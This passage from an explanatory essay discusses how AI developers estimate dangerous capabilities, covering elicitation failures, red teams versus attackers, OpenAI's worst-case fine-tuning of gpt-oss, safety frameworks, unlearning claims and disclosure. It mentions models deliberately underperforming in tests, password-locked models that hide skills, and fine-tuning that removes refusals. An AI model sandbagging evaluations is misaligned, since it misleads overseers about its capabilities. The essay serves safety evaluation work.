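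An underestimate on the proxy can grow during extrapolation. Suppose the proxy tests single steps, and a real attack needs five in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the attack 33% of the time. If better elicitation raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will complete the attack 59% of the time. A ten-point error on the proxy becomes a 26-point error in the estimate of risk, and the model crosses the 50% threshold.

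Elicitation can have two purposes. What Redwood Research calls human-bounding elicitation aims to find the most that people could get the model to do. A red team acts as attackers would, by prompting the model, building scaffolding for it or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation aims to find what the model itself might do in deployment, where some input could bring out dangerous behaviour that no test did.

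A developer can judge a red team by comparing its skill and resources with those of likely attackers. The developer has no such comparison for the model's own behaviour, so it has to argue that its elicitation would have uncovered anything the model might later do. This is even harder to argue if the model might deliberately perform worse in tests than in use.

### Ordinary reasons for elicitation to fail

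According to the essay, "boring failures" of fine-tuning are a bigger worry than a model interfering with its own training. One such failure is a shortage of examples. Expert demonstrations of a dangerous task are expensive, so a developer may be able to afford only a handful. A handful would have been enough for the password-locked models that wrote code, but the ones that hid answers to multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred.

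Human methods may also not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent trained to imitate those people might check less often and do worse. Reinforcement learning would let the model find its own approach, but only if somebody can recognize good work and the model's search happens to reach the best strategy.

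Training may be unable to bring out some skills that a model already has. Redwood Research imagines a model that keeps updating an internal memory as it works. It might learn to improve over several days of work and then be able to improve over a month, without any training on month-long tasks. Training on such long tasks often fails to converge, so a developer might have no way to train the model to show this skill.

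Fine-tuning can also miss rare failures. If a model underperforms on one training task in 100, fixing this improves its average score by at most one point, so training only weakly rewards the fix. The developer may still care a great deal about the failure if that task is the dangerous one.

These failures matter less when the aim is to bound what attackers can do. If a well-funded red team can't get enough demonstrations, a small group of attackers probably can't either. Attackers also can't use a skill that training fails to bring out, unless they have another way to elicit it. But when the aim is to bound the model's own behaviour, a failure of training is not reassuring, because the model may use the skill without any training.

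Redwood Research also gives a reason for optimism. Developers need very few examples to remove a simple habit such as refusing to answer, so other simple causes of underperformance may be just as easy to remove. How well this works is a messy empirical question, according to the essay.

### When beating the likely attackers is enough

To make a safety claim, a developer doesn't need to know everything a model could ever do. If people can reach the model only through the developer's servers, it may be enough that the red team gets more out of the model than attackers can, and that the developer tests again as methods improve. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists whose attacks it simulates. The red team can't match the whole community of AI researchers, but it can read everything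 they publish, as the terrorists can.

In terms of the earlier example, the developer needs

measured score + what attackers could add today + what new methods will add before the developer can respond < danger threshold

If the red team is at least as good as the attackers, the second term is zero. Suppose new methods add five points a year and the developer retests every six months. The third term is then about 2.5 points, so a model that scored 40% stays well below 50% until the next test. The developer can show this much more easily than it can establish an upper bound on everything in the weights.

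The comparison with attackers needs evidence. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an attempt to provide some. The company wanted an in-house method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that would match or exceed the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met in October. The test concerned safeguards rather than hidden skills, and the most capable attackers are unlikely to enter a bounty, but it is still better evidence than a developer's confidence in its staff.

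Outsiders sometimes do much better than the developer. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, one outside team got GPT-5.6 Sol to score 95%, compared with 38% under the settings OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI wasn't trying to get the highest score, and the games aren't dangerous. But the second term in the sum can clearly be very large when a developer hasn't searched hard.

Retesting has limits too. A new method can spread within six months, and gains may come in one jump rather than steadily. Withdrawing a hosted model stops further misuse, but attackers keep any instructions or working exploits they already have. The case also holds only if nobody steals the weights.

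Once a developer publishes the weights, the third term covers every improvement for as long as anyone uses the model. At five points a year, the model in the example reaches 50% after two years and 55% after three. The developer can keep testing the model, but can no longer recall other people's copies or add safeguards to them. Redwood Research doubts that any developer can build a red team to stand in for all future machine learning research.

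The best remaining defence of such a release is that better models will be available by then, so an old one will add little to what attackers could do anyway. That may be true, but it depends on what other developers release, and it is a different claim from saying that the model can't do the task.

### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for the worst case

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it was about to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

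The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

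This training could teach the model as well as elicit what it already knew, but the difference hardly matters for a safety claim about published weights, because an attacker would be willing to teach the model whatever it lacks. The inability argument therefore needs an upper bound on what the model can do after any training the attacker has the resources to do, which is higher than a bound on its latent knowledge.

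OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model it had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, the two were about equal on average. The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored 0% without hints.

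According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in either area, even after this fine-tuning. OpenAI then released it.

The study is good evidence about attackers in 2025. Few of them could have matched OpenAI's training methods, but the study also tested several others. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it propose several next actions and pick the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. In biology, having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer didn't help.

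The estimate is weaker evidence about what gpt-oss might do later. Many of the cybersecurity failures came from general problems, such as misjudging how long tools would run, making errors in using them, and giving up on promising approaches too early. Better scaffolding has fixed similar problems in other models, and Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolding as one reason they may have fallen short of the model's maximum performance. Their training sets were also small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

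gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per professional challenge to have a 75% chance of solving it at least once. An attacker searching public source code in private might manage that many, but one trying to break into a live system would probably set off an alarm long before then. Whether the model can carry out an attack in practice therefore depends partly on how many attempts the attacker can make without being detected.

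To see how much releasing gpt-oss would add to existing dangers, Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned version with other open models that they had not fine-tuned. The other models could presumably have scored higher with fine-tuning, so these low estimates probably made gpt-oss seem to add more danger than it did. Even so, on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. The researchers warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds only a little.

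### What developers' rules require

Under the OpenAI framework, evaluators try to match the attacker they have in mind. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its highest settings and the best scaffolding available. If the model's weights will be public, they also fine-tune it. The framework treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and OpenAI commits to reassessing its tests as methods change.

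Under OpenAI's framework, if a model stays below the "indicative thresholds" set for its automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. This treats a lower bound on the model's capability as an upper bound. The rule could still be reasonable if OpenAI set the thresholds low enough to allow for better elicitation, but the framework gives no figure for that margin.

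OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, repeats the statement about lower bounds and calls for "appropriate safety margins". It also notes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, although passing them doesn't prove that a model has it. These evaluations test skills that are necessary but not sufficient for an attack. How well they rule out a capability still depends on elicitation, because a model can fail an easy test that it has the skill to pass.

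METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, drew partly on the EU Code to outline a developer's safety framework. Under the outline, developers should use state-of-the-art elicitation so that they don't underestimate their models, follow scientific standards that include reproducibility, and set "appropriate" margins. That word leaves much to the judgment of the developer, who may have the most to gain from a small margin.

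The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, specified using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, measured in further scaling, between a model and the danger threshold. In October 2024, the company replaced these rules with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and to estimate informally what further scaling and research would add. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because specific methods can go out of date and the science of evaluation isn't mature enough for anyone to predict how large the buffer should be.

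The old rules had also been hard to follow. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-n sampling and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that it had substantially underestimated its models. That may be right, but in a separate study, step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on medical calculations by about 14 points. A gap of that size would have invalidated the claim in the 50% example.

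The current version of the policy, from July 2026, has no rule on elicitation effort and no fixed margin. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence and reasoning, so it can use whichever methods are best at the time. But because the policy sets no required minimum, outsiders can only judge whether the company's case is convincing.

Margins are vague partly because developers don't know how large they should be, and a false number could be worse than none. If a developer adopted a margin of 15 points because earlier models had typically gained that much, a new kind of scaffolding could suddenly make it too small. A fixed minimum of effort would be easier to defend. It would stop a developer from getting a reassuring result by hardly trying, though it wouldn't guarantee an upper bound.

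### Acting before the evidence is complete

A developer can avoid part of the problem by treating a model as dangerous unless the developer can rule the danger out. OpenAI did this with Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. One way a model can reach that level in cybersecurity is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security, monitored the model's actions and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

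On September 1, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for that evidence before acting, it would have worked with a Critical model for more than three weeks under weaker controls.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of one such precaution, OpenAI's new monitoring, at about 20%. She also reports that the company is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so its rules on elicitation may change.

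As models improve, developers can use the inability argument for fewer dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and biology, where it relies on safeguards, and as below High only in AI self-improvement. Once OpenAI treats a model as High, a low estimate can no longer exempt it from the safeguards for that level. But a low estimate can still hide that the model has reached Critical, the next threshold, so OpenAI still needs an upper bound to rule that out.

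Anthropic is in a similar position. In February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still includes the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation the possibility that they are stronger than Anthropic believes. That part of the report also makes seven other claims, including some about the models' behaviour and the chance of catching harm in time, so an underestimate would weaken the overall case but might not invalidate it.

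### Claims that knowledge is gone

A developer who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model is also making an inability argument. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score on a virology test from 70% to 30%. The lower score shows that the model gives fewer correct answers when asked in the usual way. The developer's claim is stronger, because it implies that no method could recover the lost answers. In the experiments that retrained models on some of the unlearned facts, the models recovered much of the rest.

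A claim that knowledge has been removed is more defensible if it states how much effort failed to recover that knowledge. For example, a developer could report how many steps of fine-tuning, on how much relevant text, failed to raise the model's score, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their filtered models. Readers could then compare that effort with the effort an attacker might make.

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows why it is worth checking whether removing training data had any effect. The company filtered harmful material out of the pretraining data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had no such reduction and did about as well on general tests. After both models were trained not to refuse, they also performed about equally well on biology, so halving the data had apparently left no measurable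 gap in gpt-oss's knowledge.

The researchers think this may mean that attackers would gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology, though elsewhere they accept that restoring the filtered documents could help. The comparison can't show whether it would, because it concerns the amount of biology data rather than the value of the particular documents the filter removed.

Even completely removing the knowledge from a model's weights wouldn't prove that the model can't help an attacker, because it may still be able to use a passage that contains the answer. If the attacker can find that passage, or the model can search the web for it, removing the knowledge only slows the attacker down.

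### What a safety report should disclose

Readers can't judge step 2 of the inability argument from the final score alone, because a score of 40% could come from one afternoon with a standard prompt or six months of work by a red team. They also need to know which prompts, scaffolding and training methods the evaluators tried, including the ones that failed. For each method, the report should state how much effort went into it, such as the number of demonstrations, computing budget, hours of expert work and attempts per task.

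A learning curve can show whether a model's score is still rising with more training data, which a single score can't. Suppose a model scored 32% after training on 250 demonstrations, 36% after 500 and 40% after 1,000. If it kept gaining four points with each doubling, it would pass 50% by 8,000 demonstrations, which an attacker might be able to collect. A curve that had levelled off at 40% would be more reassuring, but only about that training method. Locked models levelled off well below their known ability when they trained on the wrong kind of critique.

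The report should separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty about untried methods. A confidence interval covers chance, and more tasks or runs will narrow it. The report should also estimate how much better the model might do with untried methods, and give the evidence for that estimate. This evidence could include how much the developer's earlier models gained between their first safety test and latest retest, or how much of a planted skill the same team recovered from a password-locked model without knowing the password. Neither measurement gives a firm bound, but a developer without either has little basis for choosing a margin.

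Readers also need to know which attackers the estimate is meant to cover, what those attackers can access, and when the developer will test again. OpenAI's governance framework already has a useful rule of this kind: when the company accepts a risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its justification. For the model in the example, one such condition would be any published method that adds ten points on similar tasks.

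Current commitments cover only part of this. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each risk area and the reasons for its decision, although it may redact or summarize them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version doesn't discuss the details of the evaluations. Anthropic's Risk Reports must include the evidence on each model's capabilities, and the company discloses where it has redacted them.

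Some secrecy is justified, because a full account of how to bring out a dangerous skill would help attackers do it. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms for this reason. An outside reviewer with access to the full account can check the elicitation without publishing the method. Anthropic requires such a review when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review of any Risk Report. If the trust doesn't request one, Anthropic's own estimate of what the model can do partly determines whether a review is mandatory.
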